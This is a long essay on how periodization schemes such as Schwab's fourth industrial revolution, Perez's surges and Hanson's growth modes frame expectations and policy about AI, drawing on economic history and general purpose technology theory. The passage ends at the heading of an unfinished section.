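# How Stories About Industrial Revolutions Shape AI Policy and Expectations

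## The main schemes and what to ask of them

Governments, companies and forecasters often explain artificial intelligence by placing it in history. They call it a fourth industrial revolution, a new electricity, or the start of a new era of growth. Each phrase relies on a periodization scheme, a way of dividing history into named or numbered eras, here by technology.

The choice of comparison can greatly change what people expect from AI. Someone who compares it with electricity will expect gradual change over decades. The economist Robert Gordon, in *Is US economic growth over?* (2012), dated the central inventions of the electrical age to between 1870 and 1900 and estimated that the economy took about a hundred years to absorb them. Someone who compares AI with the whole Industrial Revolution may expect a break in growth itself. By Gordon's figures, British output per person grew by about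 0.2 per cent a year for the four centuries up to 1700, whereas American output per person doubled in 28 years in the middle of the twentieth century. The economists Trammell and Korinek take the possibility of another such break seriously, and argue that the growth rate would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, including making more machines.

These two people may agree completely about what AI can do today. They disagree about which past event it resembles.

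Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone noticed that writers were using "transformative" for both cases, and set out to separate them in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Their distinctions depend on a few terms that come up throughout this debate.

"The Industrial Revolution," without a number, refers to the change in Britain from roughly 1760 to 1850, when steam power and factories spread. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank it above electricity because self-sustaining growth began with it. Calling it the "first" industrial revolution turns a singular event into the start of a series, and people then expect later revolutions to be about as large.

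A general purpose technology is used in many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in those sectors. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which helps bakers and hardly anyone else. Electricity and the computer are the other usual examples of general purpose technologies. Such a technology need not cause anything on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A technology can also matter without being general purpose. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of nuclear weapons, which permanently changed war and have few uses outside it.

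Economists look for the effects of a general purpose technology in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If a mill weaves 3 per cent more cloth than last year with the same number of workers and looms, its total factor productivity has grown by 3 per cent. This is a rough measure of technical progress because it also includes anything else the statisticians missed.

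Finally, a reference class is the set of past cases from which someone forecasts a new one. Someone who expects decades of gradual change has put AI in a class with electricity, and perhaps with steam and computers, while someone who expects a break in the growth trend has put it with the Industrial Revolution and the invention of farming. Both classes contain only a few cases, none of them chosen at random.

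### Six schemes side by side

The best-known scheme comes from Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Schwab, 2016) lists a first revolution of steam and railways, a second of electricity and the assembly line, a third of computers, and a fourth that began around 2000 and is marked partly by AI. Schwab knew that some academics would consider the newest developments part of the third, and gave three reasons for counting a fourth: the speed of the change, its breadth and depth, and its effect on whole systems.

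Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer, adviser to the European Union and author of *The Third Industrial Revolution*, objected straight away. In *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires With Its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme*, Rifkin (2016) pointed out that digital technology had shown all three qualities for decades, so they could hardly mark the start of a fourth revolution. Gordon also counts three industrial revolutions. In *The Case Against a Major Revival of Productivity Growth*, Gordon (2018) put AI and robots in the third and remarked that AI had been around for at least twenty years.

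Rifkin and Gordon agree on the number of industrial revolutions and on which one AI belongs to, but they expect opposite things. Gordon thinks the third revolution was weaker than the second and that its effect on productivity is largely over. Asked about this view in Prospect's *The zero marginal cost society*, Rifkin rejected it outright and ranked the new digital networks with electrification.

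Carlota Perez, a scholar of innovation, counts five "great surges of development", each a cluster of related technologies with its own cheap input and its own infrastructure. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) puts AI inside the fifth, the computing and communications revolution that started in the 1970s. She compares it to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production and changed nearly every industry without starting an age of their own.

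The Japanese government's scheme, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0*, starts much earlier in history. It begins with the hunting society (1.0), continues through the agricultural, industrial and information societies, and proposes a fifth for Japan to aim for. The Cabinet adopted the idea on 22 January 2016, during the Davos meeting on Schwab's fourth revolution. A white paper from the science ministry, MEXT (2023), opens with a drawing of all five societies, with AI guiding people in the fifth.

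Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sorts eras by how quickly the economy doubles, regardless of the machines people used. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three growth modes to estimates of world output: hunting, farming and industry. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson listed computers with fire, writing and plastics among the inventions that did not change the growth rate of their era, but wrote that human-level machine intelligence could start the next mode. The magazine strengthened Hanson's wording. In the printed article, Hanson "expects" a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson explained on the blog Overcoming Bias that the draft had said only that one "may" come.

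| Scheme | Eras | Dates | Computers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab | Four industrial revolutions | About 1760–1840; late 19th to early 20th century; from the 1960s; from about 2000 | Third | Fourth |
| Rifkin | Three industrial revolutions | 19th century; 20th century; now under way, with a transition of thirty to forty years | Third | Third |
| Gordon | Three industrial revolutions | 1750–1830 (1770–1840 in the 2018 version); 1870–1900; from about 1960 | Third | Third |
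| Perez | Five surges | From the 1770s; 1830s; 1870s; 1910s; 1970s | Fifth | Fifth, perhaps as its third leap |
| Japan's Cabinet Office | Five societies | No dates for the first four; the fifth is a goal, set in 2016 | Society 4.0 | Society 5.0 |
| Hanson | Three growth modes | Hunting from about 2 million years ago; farming from about 10,000 years ago; industry in the last few centuries | Within industry | Could start a fourth mode |

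The schemes number their stages differently. Schwab's third revolution is about computers, Perez's third is about steel and heavy engineering in the 1870s, and Japan's Society 3.0 begins with the steam engine. The fourth stage is AI and sensors for Schwab, Henry Ford's assembly line for Perez, and the information society that Japan wants to move beyond in the Japanese scheme. Perez's fifth revolution began about half a century ago, while Japan's Society 5.0 has not yet arrived.

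The schemes also place the same technology in different revolutions. Railways help set off Schwab's first revolution and define Perez's second. Electricity leads the second revolution for Schwab, Rifkin and Gordon, while Perez treats it as a branch of the third, because generators and long-distance cables depended on cheap steel.

The labels are easily confused. In the slides *Will Robots and AI Revolutionize Productivity Growth?*, Gordon (2021) used a passage by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as an example of people predicting a fourth industrial revolution. The passage itself refers to a "second machine age". Brynjolfsson and McAfee divide industrial history into only two parts, one in which machines replaced muscle and one in which they replace brainwork. Gordon's reading is fair enough, since Schwab also cites the pair as allies, but a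 reader who went only by the numbers would think they were talking about something else.

### Fit, influence and error

People arguing about these schemes often conflate three questions: whether a scheme fits the historical record, whether it influences anyone's decisions, and, if it does, whether that influence misleads them.

Economic historians can judge a scheme's fit by checking whether its eras begin where the author puts them and whether anything in the data changes at the boundaries between them. Some dates are easy to check. Schwab names railway construction as a trigger of a revolution that began about 1760, but *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (Perez, 2017) puts the British railway boom in the 1840s, after Schwab's first revolution has ended. Other disputes are harder to settle because the schemes are based on different measures. Perez looks for clusters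 of technologies and Hanson for changes in the growth rate, so a date that is right for one may be meaningless for the other.

Showing that a scheme influenced a policy takes a different sort of evidence, namely that the decision would have gone differently under another story. A mention in a strategy document is not enough, because the scheme may have been added after the decision. A ministry might, for example, decide to fund robotics and then look for a historical preface. Perez acknowledges that people usually divide up history with a recommendation in mind, for "proposing action or defending inaction".

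Promoters' intentions are easier to establish than their stories' effects. Schwab complained that the world lacked a "consistent, positive and common narrative" about the fourth industrial revolution, and wanted one partly to avoid a popular backlash. That is good evidence that he meant the story to have an effect, but it doesn't show whether it had one.

The hardest question is whether the influence misleads, because answering it requires some idea of what a better-informed decision would have been. How well the story fits the history does not settle it. A minister who takes Schwab's count of industrial revolutions literally and lays cable to remote villages has a doubtful grasp of history, but the policy may well be good. Conversely, a forecaster can take a delay that did hold for electric motors and apply it to AI, where it may not.

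*The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, by Ian Moll of the University of the Witwatersrand, shows why these distinctions are useful and how tempting it is to skip them. Moll finds sparse evidence of a fourth revolution in social, political, cultural or economic institutions, and infers that attention should turn to how the label serves the interests of elites. That is a reasonable research plan, but the label's poor fit is not evidence of what it does for anyone, so the claim about elites needs its own support.

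### Timing, urgency and rules

If a scheme does affect decisions about AI, it probably does so by influencing how soon people expect effects, how much they think they would lose by being late, or what they think governments should regulate and when.

Conclusions about timing depend heavily on the start date someone chooses for AI. Gordon chose around 1998. American and western European productivity had grown by only 0.5 per cent a year since 2010, and Gordon therefore doubted that AI and robots would bring back rates of 2.5 per cent or more. Someone who dates the start to the language models of the 2020s can accept these figures and learn almost nothing from them about AI.

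Schwab notes that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet spread across the globe in less than a decade, which suggests that new technologies are spreading faster. Kishtainy is more cautious. Computers produced economic gains faster than steam did, so AI may produce them faster than earlier general purpose technologies, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the most optimistic growth forecasts.

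Investors have the same problem. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) used Perez's five revolutions to judge the data-centre spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which it put at $750 billion over two years, and warned of a crash. Yet Perez had dated the great bubbles of the current surge to the 1990s and 2000s. On that dating, the characteristic crash has already happened, and her scheme does not obviously predict a fall in AI shares. Investors can therefore use the same five revolutions to justify either worry or indifference, depending on where in the fifth they place the present.

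Numbered eras create urgency because they give countries a sequence to fall behind in. Schwab counts the people still waiting for earlier revolutions, 1.3 billion without electricity and 4 billion without the internet, and calls existing institutions for managing the fourth inadequate or absent. Japan's Cabinet Office makes reaching the next era a national goal. Gordon's three revolutions create much less urgency. In his account, the most important inventions could happen only once and have already happened, so countries have no later stage to hurry towards, and his concerns are debt, schooling and inequality.

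Perez makes the most explicit argument about rules. She says that in the early decades of a technological revolution, governments stand back while financiers pay for experiments. Later, when the technology's potential is clear and social stability is at risk, governments have to bring in new institutions and regulation. Someone who thinks AI has just begun a new revolution therefore has a historical reason to leave it alone, while someone who thinks AI belongs to the middle of an old one has a reason to act now. Perez takes the second view, but most of the rules she draws from it are not about AI. She mainly wants governments to reconnect finance with the real economy.

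The number given to the current industrial revolution may not matter this much to everyone. Rifkin insists that it does, and devotes a whole article to arguing that we are in the third rather than the fourth. But he and Schwab, who argues for the fourth, want governments to watch for at least one of the same dangers. Rifkin warns of new corporate monopolies, and Schwab warns of a few platforms dominating their markets.

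## Texts that number the industrial revolutions

### How the Industrial Revolution became a period

The French writers who coined the phrase "industrial revolution" did not number it. In the 1820s and 1830s they mostly used it as a figure of speech, comparing the changes that new spinning machines brought to textile towns such as Rouen with the political revolutions of 1789 and 1830. Donald Coleman's *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution* (1989) traces the phrase from these early uses. In 1837 the French economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England, and two years later the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne devoted a chapter to it.

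Friedrich Engels turned the figure of speech into an event with a cause and a result. His *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) starts the history of the English working class with the steam engine and cotton machinery, and credits them with "an industrial revolution" that changed the whole of society. Engels called this well known, but Coleman could find hardly anyone in England who used the term at the time. "Industry" still usually meant hard work there, and people associated revolutions with other countries. John Stuart Mill did write in 1848 that the opening of foreign trade sometimes caused "a complete industrial revolution", but he toned this down in later editions to "a sort of industrial revolution".

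Arnold Toynbee, an Oxford reformer and the uncle of the better-known historian of the same name, brought the idea into English teaching. He lectured on it at Balliol College in 1881 and 1882, and the lectures came out as a book in 1884, a year after his death. Toynbee thought the essence of the Industrial Revolution was that competition replaced the medieval regulations on how people produced and distributed wealth. He saw the factory system, rapid population growth, the enclosure of farmland and rising rents as symptoms. By his definition, another industrial revolution would need an equally deep change in the rules of economic life. Most of the schemes that now number the revolutions name each one after its machines, and so leave out the kind of change Toynbee considered essential.

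Engels and Toynbee agreed about the period and its suffering, but Engels wanted workers to overthrow the state, while Toynbee wanted the state to intervene on their behalf. In the 1970s, as British mills and shipyards closed, conservatives began to praise the same period as a triumph of free enterprise. Margaret Thatcher wrote the foreword to one such account in 1978 and blamed "our Socialist academics" for the gloomy version. Coleman calls the Industrial Revolution a myth in the anthropologist's sense, a story that carries a group's beliefs, and thinks the myth had passed, at least in part, from the Left to the Right.

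Historians kept revising the story too. David Cannadine (1984), in *The present and the past in the English industrial revolution 1880-1980*, argued that their revisions followed the economic worries of their time. Up to the 1920s, when reformers were surveying urban poverty, historians stressed the human damage. From the mid-1920s to the early 1950s, amid war and slumps, they described industrialization as a series of cycles. From the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, while Western economies boomed and economists were working out how poor countries could develop, they described it as the first case of economic growth. Cannadine found that after 1974, when growth faltered, they described a slower and less spectacular change. Later growth estimates strengthened this view, but Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, thought it rested on unreliable data.

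This pattern is easy to see but hard to prove, because Cannadine had only one country and four phases to work with, and every decade has several economic worries that could supply a match. A worry can also lead a historian to something true. Low estimates of growth in the 1780s, for example, are not wrong just because someone produced them during a slump. Still, the pattern gives some reason to expect that people who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution will choose the version that suits their concern, Engels's if they fear for jobs and the growth economists' if they fear stagnation.

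Policy debates also influenced histories of industrialization. *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes economic historians who studied British industrialization while actively debating free markets and state intervention.

### Fourth revolutions before Schwab's

Once the Industrial Revolution was seen as a period, people could look for others like it. Scholars proposed industrial revolutions as far back as the Bronze Age, and Coleman notes that by the 1950s engineers and science writers were announcing that factory automation would bring a second one. In a Slate article published just after the 2016 Davos meeting, Elizabeth Garbee showed that the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" was more than 75 years old and had come back every decade or two. Others used lower numbers for their own time, including the foreign policy writer David Rothkopf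 (2012) in *The Third Industrial Revolution*.

| Date | Who announced it | What would bring it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Albert Carr, in *America's Last Chance* | Modern communications | Fourth |
| 1948 | A writer Garbee does not name | Atomic energy and supersonic flight | Fourth |
| 1950s | Engineers and science writers | Factory automation | Second |
| 1955 | A writer Garbee does not name | Electronics | Fourth |
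| 1970s | A writer Garbee does not name | Computers, with atomic energy to follow | Fourth |
| 1984 | Walt Rostow, economic historian | Information technology | Fourth |
| 2000 | The White House | Nanotechnology | "Next" |
| 2012 | Rothkopf | New infrastructure and a changed workforce | Third |

Writers in the 1950s attributed either a second or a fourth industrial revolution to much the same equipment. Carr had counted three revolutions by 1940, before electronic computers were in use. Schwab's third revolution is the computer, so the two cannot be counting the same three. The number mostly reflects how many earlier eras an author chose to recognise.

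Garbee's evidence is limited. One book by Carr does not show that the phrase was in popular use in 1940, and in the passage Garbee quotes, Carr treats communications as "merely" a further manifestation of the Industrial Revolution. The Rostow line is a secondhand report of his view. The nanotechnology case also doesn't fit Garbee's conclusion that the phrase failed each time to attract any economic, social or political capital. The Clinton administration put "the next industrial revolution" in the title of its budget document for a national nanotechnology programme, and Congress funded the programme. Congress might have funded it without the slogan, but the slogan is unlikely to have hurt its chances.

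The failed candidates are most useful for judging the lists of past industrial revolutions that people draw up today, which include only the candidates that worked out. A reader of such a list sees steam, electricity and computers, each followed by enormous change, and concludes that technologies of this kind reliably bring revolutions. People in 1948 had a set of promising technologies, among them atomic power and supersonic aircraft, and could not tell which of them later historians would list.

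A forecaster deciding how far to trust a new announcement should therefore use past announcements as the reference class. Electronics and computers changed most industries, so the announcements of 1955 and the 1970s were right about the technology, and only the number they gave the revolution went out of use. The 1948 announcement was more wrong, because nuclear plants now supply electricity alongside other kinds of power station, supersonic passenger flights began and later ended, and neither brought a new age. But Garbee's list can't supply a success rate, because she searched for the phrase. It leaves out everyone who announced a new era under another name, and every technology that became important without an announcement.

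### Long waves

Another way of numbering eras began with price statistics. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev collected figures on prices, interest rates, wages, trade, and coal and iron output in the main industrial countries since the late eighteenth century. He removed the long-run trend, averaged out the ordinary business cycle, and saw two and a half waves of about fifty years each, the original "long waves". They showed up most clearly in prices, and two and a half waves are very few from which to infer a regular cycle.

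Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist at Harvard, proposed a cause for these waves in 1939. In his account, major innovations come in bunches because one entrepreneur's success makes it easier for others to follow. Each bunch sets off a boom, which ends when imitators have competed away the profits and older firms are failing. Schumpeter matched one wave to cotton, iron and steam, another to railways, and another to electricity, chemicals and cars. The economist Simon Kuznets, reviewing Schumpeter's book in 1940, thought it had not explained why the bunches should come half a century apart. According to Cannadine, historians in the decades when Kondratiev and Schumpeter were writing also saw industrialization as a series of cycles.

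Christopher Freeman, an economist at the University of Sussex, moved attention from the date of an invention to its spread. An electric motor does little for an economy until there are power stations, trained electricians and factories laid out to use it. Each of these makes the others more worthwhile, so they tend to spread together, and the boom can come decades after the invention. This partly answers Kuznets, since it explains why related technologies would cluster, but not why the clusters would come at regular intervals.

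Perez, who worked with Freeman, dropped the regular price cycle and kept the clusters. In her theory, each of five surges starts with a conspicuous event and then follows the same sequence. The events are Richard Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, the trials of the Rocket locomotive in 1829, Andrew Carnegie's steelworks in 1875, Ford's Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971.

The first few decades are the *installation* period. Financiers back new firms and infrastructure, older industries decline, inequality grows, and investors eventually bid up prices until the market crashes. The *turning point* follows, a stretch of recession and political conflict during which governments may or may not change the institutions that suited the old technologies. If they do, the *deployment* period begins. Established producers replace financiers as leaders, the technology spreads to the rest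 of the economy, and more people share in the gains. Eventually markets become saturated, and investors with idle money look for something new to finance.

Mass production is Perez's clearest example. Installation ran from the Model T to the crash of 1929. During the turning point of the 1930s and the war, governments introduced bank regulation, social insurance and a new international monetary system. Deployment came with the post-war boom, when workers with steady wages and mortgages bought the cars and refrigerators that the factories could make.

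Perez bases her policy advice on the same sequence. She thinks that the information technology surge has been stuck at the turning point since the crashes of 2000 and 2008, and that governments should now give investors a direction, as their predecessors did in the 1930s and 1940s. She recommends steering them toward environmentally friendly growth, partly by taxing energy and materials more and labour less, so that firms use digital technology to save resources.

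Perez's theory is hard to test because it makes prosperity depend on what governments do. Good decades would support it, but their absence could be explained by governments missing their chance, so nothing that happens after 2008 can easily count against the sequence itself. Her evidence for the sequence is four completed surges, which she divided into periods already knowing how they ended. It would be safer to treat her advice as a reading of the 1930s and 1940s and judge it on that basis.

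### From Foreign Affairs to Davos

Schwab's version had an advantage over earlier versions of the fourth revolution because he ran an organisation that could put it in front of heads of government and chief executives within weeks. He set out the idea in the magazine Foreign Affairs on 12 December 2015. The article also led a Foreign Affairs anthology, which the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2016) recommended, and General Electric published the text on its website on 17 January as *The 4th Industrial Revolution* (2016). The Forum promoted the book with a press release, *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016). People attending Davos got a free copy, according to Resilience's *Can we Afford the Energy Demands of "the Fourth Industrial Revolution"?* (2016), while everyone else paid $9.91 for the electronic edition.

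The meeting opened on 20 January, less than six weeks after the article, under the title "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". Fortune (2016) described this as an improvement on the Forum's usual themes, such as "Resilient Dynamism" in 2013, which it considered too vague to mean anything. On the first day the Forum held a televised session with Al Jazeera, *The Promise of Progress* (2016), which it advertised by asking whether the Fourth Industrial Revolution was failing the middle class. Whether panellists answered yes or no, they would be assuming that there was such a revolution.

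After Davos, Schwab repeated the case before the Forum's summer meeting in China, and in 2018 he published a second book on the subject with Nicholas Davis, a member of the Forum's executive committee. In 2019 the Journal of International Affairs devoted an issue to the theme. It opened with a foreword by Schwab, followed by *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an article by Thomas Philbeck and Nicholas Davis (2019), both of the Forum.

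Rifkin was promoting a rival scheme at the same time. His Foundation on Economic Trends, which has an obvious interest in telling this story, reports that the Chinese premier Li Keqiang read his book on the third industrial revolution and told state planners to study it. In late 2016 Rifkin opened a conference for the UBS Center in Zurich. The centre's own report, Maura Wyler's *The rise of the machines* (2016), did not take sides and began by saying that unprecedented change was coming, whether people called it the third or the fourth industrial revolution.

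Documents like these are good evidence of where a phrase came from, who repeated it and who paid for the repetition. They can also show copying, as when two authors make the same unusual mistake or list the same technologies in the same order. They are poor evidence of the phrase's effect. *Fourth industrial revolution and productivity growth* (2021) quotes President Biden's remark that year that the world was "in the middle of the fourth" industrial revolution. The remark shows that the phrase had reached Biden or his speechwriters, but not whether it changed any decision. Documents also miss the influence on officials who absorb the idea of a sequence of revolutions but never use the words.

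### Speed, scope and systems impact

Schwab's three reasons for counting a fourth revolution were its speed, its scope and its impact on whole systems. These criteria justify a separate count only if they are true of the years since about 2000, when his fourth revolution begins, and not of his third, the computer revolution from the 1960s to the 1990s.

Schwab says that the present revolution is moving at an exponential pace and that earlier ones moved at a linear pace. As Garbee points out, anything that grows by a constant proportion grows exponentially. Rifkin adds that computer chips had been doubling in capacity for decades, all through Schwab's third revolution. Exponential growth also makes recent change look exceptional at every point on the curve. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the last step adds 8, more than the 7 added by all the earlier steps together, and an observer could truthfully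 make the same comparison after any later doubling. To justify a boundary around 2000, the doubling itself would have to speed up at about that time.

Schwab's contrast between the slow spread of the spindle and the fast spread of the internet does not support his case either. He lists the internet among the technologies of his third revolution, so the example separates the third from the first. Smartphones do belong to the fourth revolution. Schwab notes that Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 and that there were about 2 billion smartphones by the end of 2015. They spread very fast, but roughly as fast as he says the internet did.

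Schwab uses "scope" to mean the number of technologies that are combining, especially the mixing of physical, digital and biological ones. Rifkin replied that digital technology works by turning sounds, pictures and living things into information, so it has always mixed them. Moll points out that the Industrial Revolution already combined spinning machines, weaving machines and Watt's steam engine.

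Biology may be Schwab's best case for a separate fourth revolution. The enzymes with which scientists cut and join DNA came from bacteria and owed little to computing, so Rifkin is too quick to claim that biology reduces to information. A revolution in engineering living things could reasonably count as separate from the computer revolution. But it would have started earlier than Schwab's, because biologists were splicing genes in the 1970s, and it would have little to do with AI, mobile internet and cheap sensors, the technologies Schwab names as characteristic of the fourth.

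*Systems impact.* Schwab compares the three largest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three largest in Silicon Valley in 2014. Both groups had revenues of about $250 billion, but the Detroit companies employed 1.2 million people and the Silicon Valley companies 137,000, so revenue per employee was almost nine times higher in Silicon Valley. Inflation and outsourced manufacturing explain part of the gap. The larger problem is that Detroit represents the assembly line, which belongs to Schwab's second revolution, and Silicon Valley the computer, which belongs to his third. The comparison therefore again fails to show the boundary he needs to establish, between the third revolution and the fourth.

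Schwab's wording of the criteria varied. The book puts changes to "who" we are under breadth and depth. The World Economic Forum's *An interview with Professor Klaus Schwab on the theme of our meeting* (2016), published that June, makes the possibility of changing what it means to be human the criterion of impact, and uses scope to mean that everybody will feel the effects. An enthusiast for atomic energy in 1948 could have applied either version, because he expected rapid change that would affect everyone and transform whole systems. The criteria describe how large a change will turn out to be, and in a technology's early years the only evidence for that is what people expect of it.

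Perez's test is harder to pass, because a new surge needs its own cheap input and its own infrastructure, and an observer can check for both at the time. Rifkin's test has a similar advantage, because it requires a new way of communicating, a new source of energy and a new means of transport to converge. In the nineteenth century these were the telegraph and steam-powered printing, coal, and the railway. In the twentieth they were the telephone and broadcasting, oil, and the car. Today, he says, they are the internet, renewable energy on a digital grid, and vehicles that will soon drive themselves.

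Rifkin rejects Schwab's fourth revolution because there has been no further set of three new technologies, in communication, energy and transport. But his formula does not account for cotton. The spinning mills that led people to talk of an industrial revolution were running decades before the telegraph or a national railway network.

### An ideology or a tool

Moll thinks arguments about criteria miss the purpose of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. He sees it as an ideology, a set of beliefs so familiar that people no longer notice they hold them. The free-market order that the Davos elite had championed lost public trust after the 2008 financial crisis. Moll argues that the story of technology being about to remake everything draws attention away from this loss of trust and encourages people to think that machines, rather than political choices, cause social change. Governments then invest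 in the technologies that the companies at Davos sell.

Moll supports this partly with reasonable evidence that later texts imitate Schwab's. Like his, they name between seven and fifteen impressive technologies, say these are converging as never before, predict that every part of life will change, and cite the earlier revolutions as precedents, with one or two machines for each.

Moll's most concrete evidence about interests concerns jobs. In 2016 Schwab wrote that the outcome would probably lie somewhere between a new era of prosperity and mass unemployment. By 2018 the Forum was forecasting that a new division of work between people and machines would eliminate 75 million jobs and create 133 million. Moll found in the appendices that the Forum had asked senior corporate managers what they expected in their own companies and extrapolated their answers to the whole world. This is a serious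 flaw that probably biases the forecast towards good news, but the bias need not come from ideology, since managers tend to be optimistic about their own plans whatever they believe about industrial revolutions.

*Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'*, a later article by Moll (2023), surveyed more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles for the technologies that people attribute to the fourth revolution. Scientists and academics named much the same technologies as the general public. Between July 2020 and August 2021, blockchain joined the most popular terms, which Moll attributes to the growing trade in Bitcoin. A historical era seems unlikely to gain a defining technology in thirteen months, so the list seems to reflect what is in the news.

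Moll then traces each technology back to the computer revolution. The first digitally programmed industrial robot started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961, Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network in 1957, and staff at Carnegie Mellon University connected a drinks machine to their computers in the early 1980s. This history is useful, but the same reasoning would rule out the first Industrial Revolution, because Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, half a century before the revolution's usual start date. The age of an invention is a poor guide to when it will start to matter. Moll also completed the article before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it cannot show whether neural networks have since become more than a late product of the 1950s.

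Moll's broader test has a similar problem. It counts a period as an industrial revolution only if the economy, politics and society have all changed fundamentally. The Industrial Revolution would have failed this test in 1790. Most of Britain's governing class and many of its best-known writers seem not to have noticed it at the time. A negative result a few years after Davos is therefore weaker evidence than Moll takes it to be.

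Engels, Toynbee and Thatcher each used the older label, "industrial revolution", for their own purposes, which also complicates the claim about whom the newer label serves. In his remark about the fourth revolution, Biden compared the moment with 1932, the year Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt, a comparison that does not seem to support leaving things to the market.

Philbeck and Davis defend the label on different grounds from Schwab's. They concede that neither the term nor the concept is especially academic, and they leave the proper division of history to historians. They distinguish their concept from Germany's Industrie 4.0, which covers only manufacturing. They justify the word "fourth" by arguing that each revolution builds on the one before. Computers needed electricity, and the newest technologies depend on computers and networks. This describes the technologies well, but it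 gives no rule for where one revolution ends and the next begins. Smartphones depend on the internet, and the internet depended on computers, so by this reasoning smartphones and the internet could each count as a revolution.

More importantly, Philbeck and Davis defend the idea as a tool for getting people to think about technology and act together, as well as a description of history. They say the important work now is shaping the revolution, not defining it further. If people should judge the idea only as a tool, Rifkin's objections and most of Moll's are beside the point, because a tool can be useful without being true. But this one probably works only on people who take it as a description. A minister, for example, is unlikely to reorganise a department for a revolution that its own promoters defend mainly as an aid to thinking.

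Schwab meant "fourth industrial revolution" as a description. He wrote that it would be as powerful and historically important as the other three, and that momentous change was inevitable. Chris Barton (2021), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Will Not Bring the Future We Want*, objects to the claim of inevitability because people stop criticising a technology once they believe it is coming whatever they do. Barton's example is ride-sharing, which Schwab praises for letting people travel without owning a vehicle. Buses and trains already did that, but Schwab's account treats them as part of the past and ride-sharing as a reason for society to adapt.

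Philbeck and Davis do not want people to give in to technology. They ask governments to think about whole systems instead of single inventions, make sure technology empowers citizens rather than directing them, make decisions together and deliberately, and treat ethics as part of design. None of this advice depends on numbering the revolutions, so a government could follow all of it even if it thought it was still in the third industrial revolution or had never heard of any of them.

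## Theory and tests of general purpose technologies

Economists can compare AI with steam or electricity without numbering industrial revolutions, usually by asking whether AI is a general purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan of Stanford University and Manuel Trajtenberg of Tel Aviv University introduced this concept in the 1990s. Their 1995 paper, *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*, is the source of the three features in the usual definition: wide use, continued improvement and further inventions by the users.

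The Economist's *The AI boom* concludes that AI has all three features of a general purpose technology, then asks when the economic revolution will begin. The theory explains why such inventions may get too little investment, and economists have some reasonable ways to check whether a technology is widely useful. But neither the theory nor these checks give much reason to expect a revolution or a date for when one would begin.

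### Why nobody builds the better motor

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one *upstream* industry makes the general purpose technology and many *downstream* industries use it. The upstream industry, which might make electric motors, decides how much to spend on improving them. Each downstream industry, such as textiles or printing, decides how much to spend on its own inventions that rely on motors, such as a loom with a built-in motor.

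Spending on better motors and spending on inventions that use them each make the other more worthwhile. Loom designers can do more with a better motor, and a motor company earns more from improving its motor if people have already designed looms and printing presses around it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this *innovational complementarity*. Let *z* be the quality of the motor, *T* the effort that an industry puts into its own inventions, and *V*(*z*, *T*) what the industry gains. Innovational complementarity means that an extra unit of *T* adds more to *V* when *z* is higher.

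Two spillovers lead companies to invest too little. One is between the maker of a technology and its users. Suppose a better motor would cost 20 to develop, earn its maker 10 and benefit its users by 20. The total benefit of 30 exceeds the cost by 10, but the maker doesn't develop the motor because its own gain of 10 is less than the cost.

The motor maker could try to collect more of the users' gains by charging a higher price. But users who expect to hand over most of their gains will spend less on designing machines around the motor, and the maker will sell fewer motors. Users face the same problem, because an industry that designs better machines increases the demand for motors, and some of the benefit goes to the motor maker.

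The other spillover is between users. Suppose four industries use the motor, and each would gain 5 from the better one without changing anything else. Each could also redesign its machines at a cost of 6. The redesign is worth 5 with the present motor and 8 with the better one. Each industry that redesigns also buys more motors, which adds 3 to what the maker would earn from the improvement.

If one industry redesigns alone, it spends 6 and gains 5. The maker's expected earnings from the better motor rise from 10 to 13, still less than the 20 it would cost to develop, so the maker doesn't develop it and the industry loses 1. If all four industries redesign, the maker expects to earn 22 and develops the motor. Each industry then gains 5 from the motor and 8 from the redesign, for a net gain of 7 after the 6 it spent. Every company would prefer this outcome, but no industry wants to go first.

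Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) think in *Deep learning, deep change?* that AI could suffer from this kind of coordination failure. When a technology is changing quickly and is hard to predict, potential users may wait to adopt it, and the people who could supply the skills, infrastructure and standards may wait too. Sometimes one use of a technology happens to benefit another. Cheap microchips made the video-game industry possible, and the industry's growth spurred the development of graphics processors. AI researchers later trained neural networks on these processors, which people who bought games in the 1990s had unknowingly helped to fund.

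In the first example, a subsidy of a little more than 10 would get the motor developed. A large customer could have the same effect by promising to buy the better version. In the second example, the four industries could sign a joint agreement to redesign their machines. The model therefore justifies government help only if governments know roughly how large the gains are and who will get them. A government that overestimated the users' gains could pay for a motor that was not worth developing.

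### Slumps before booms

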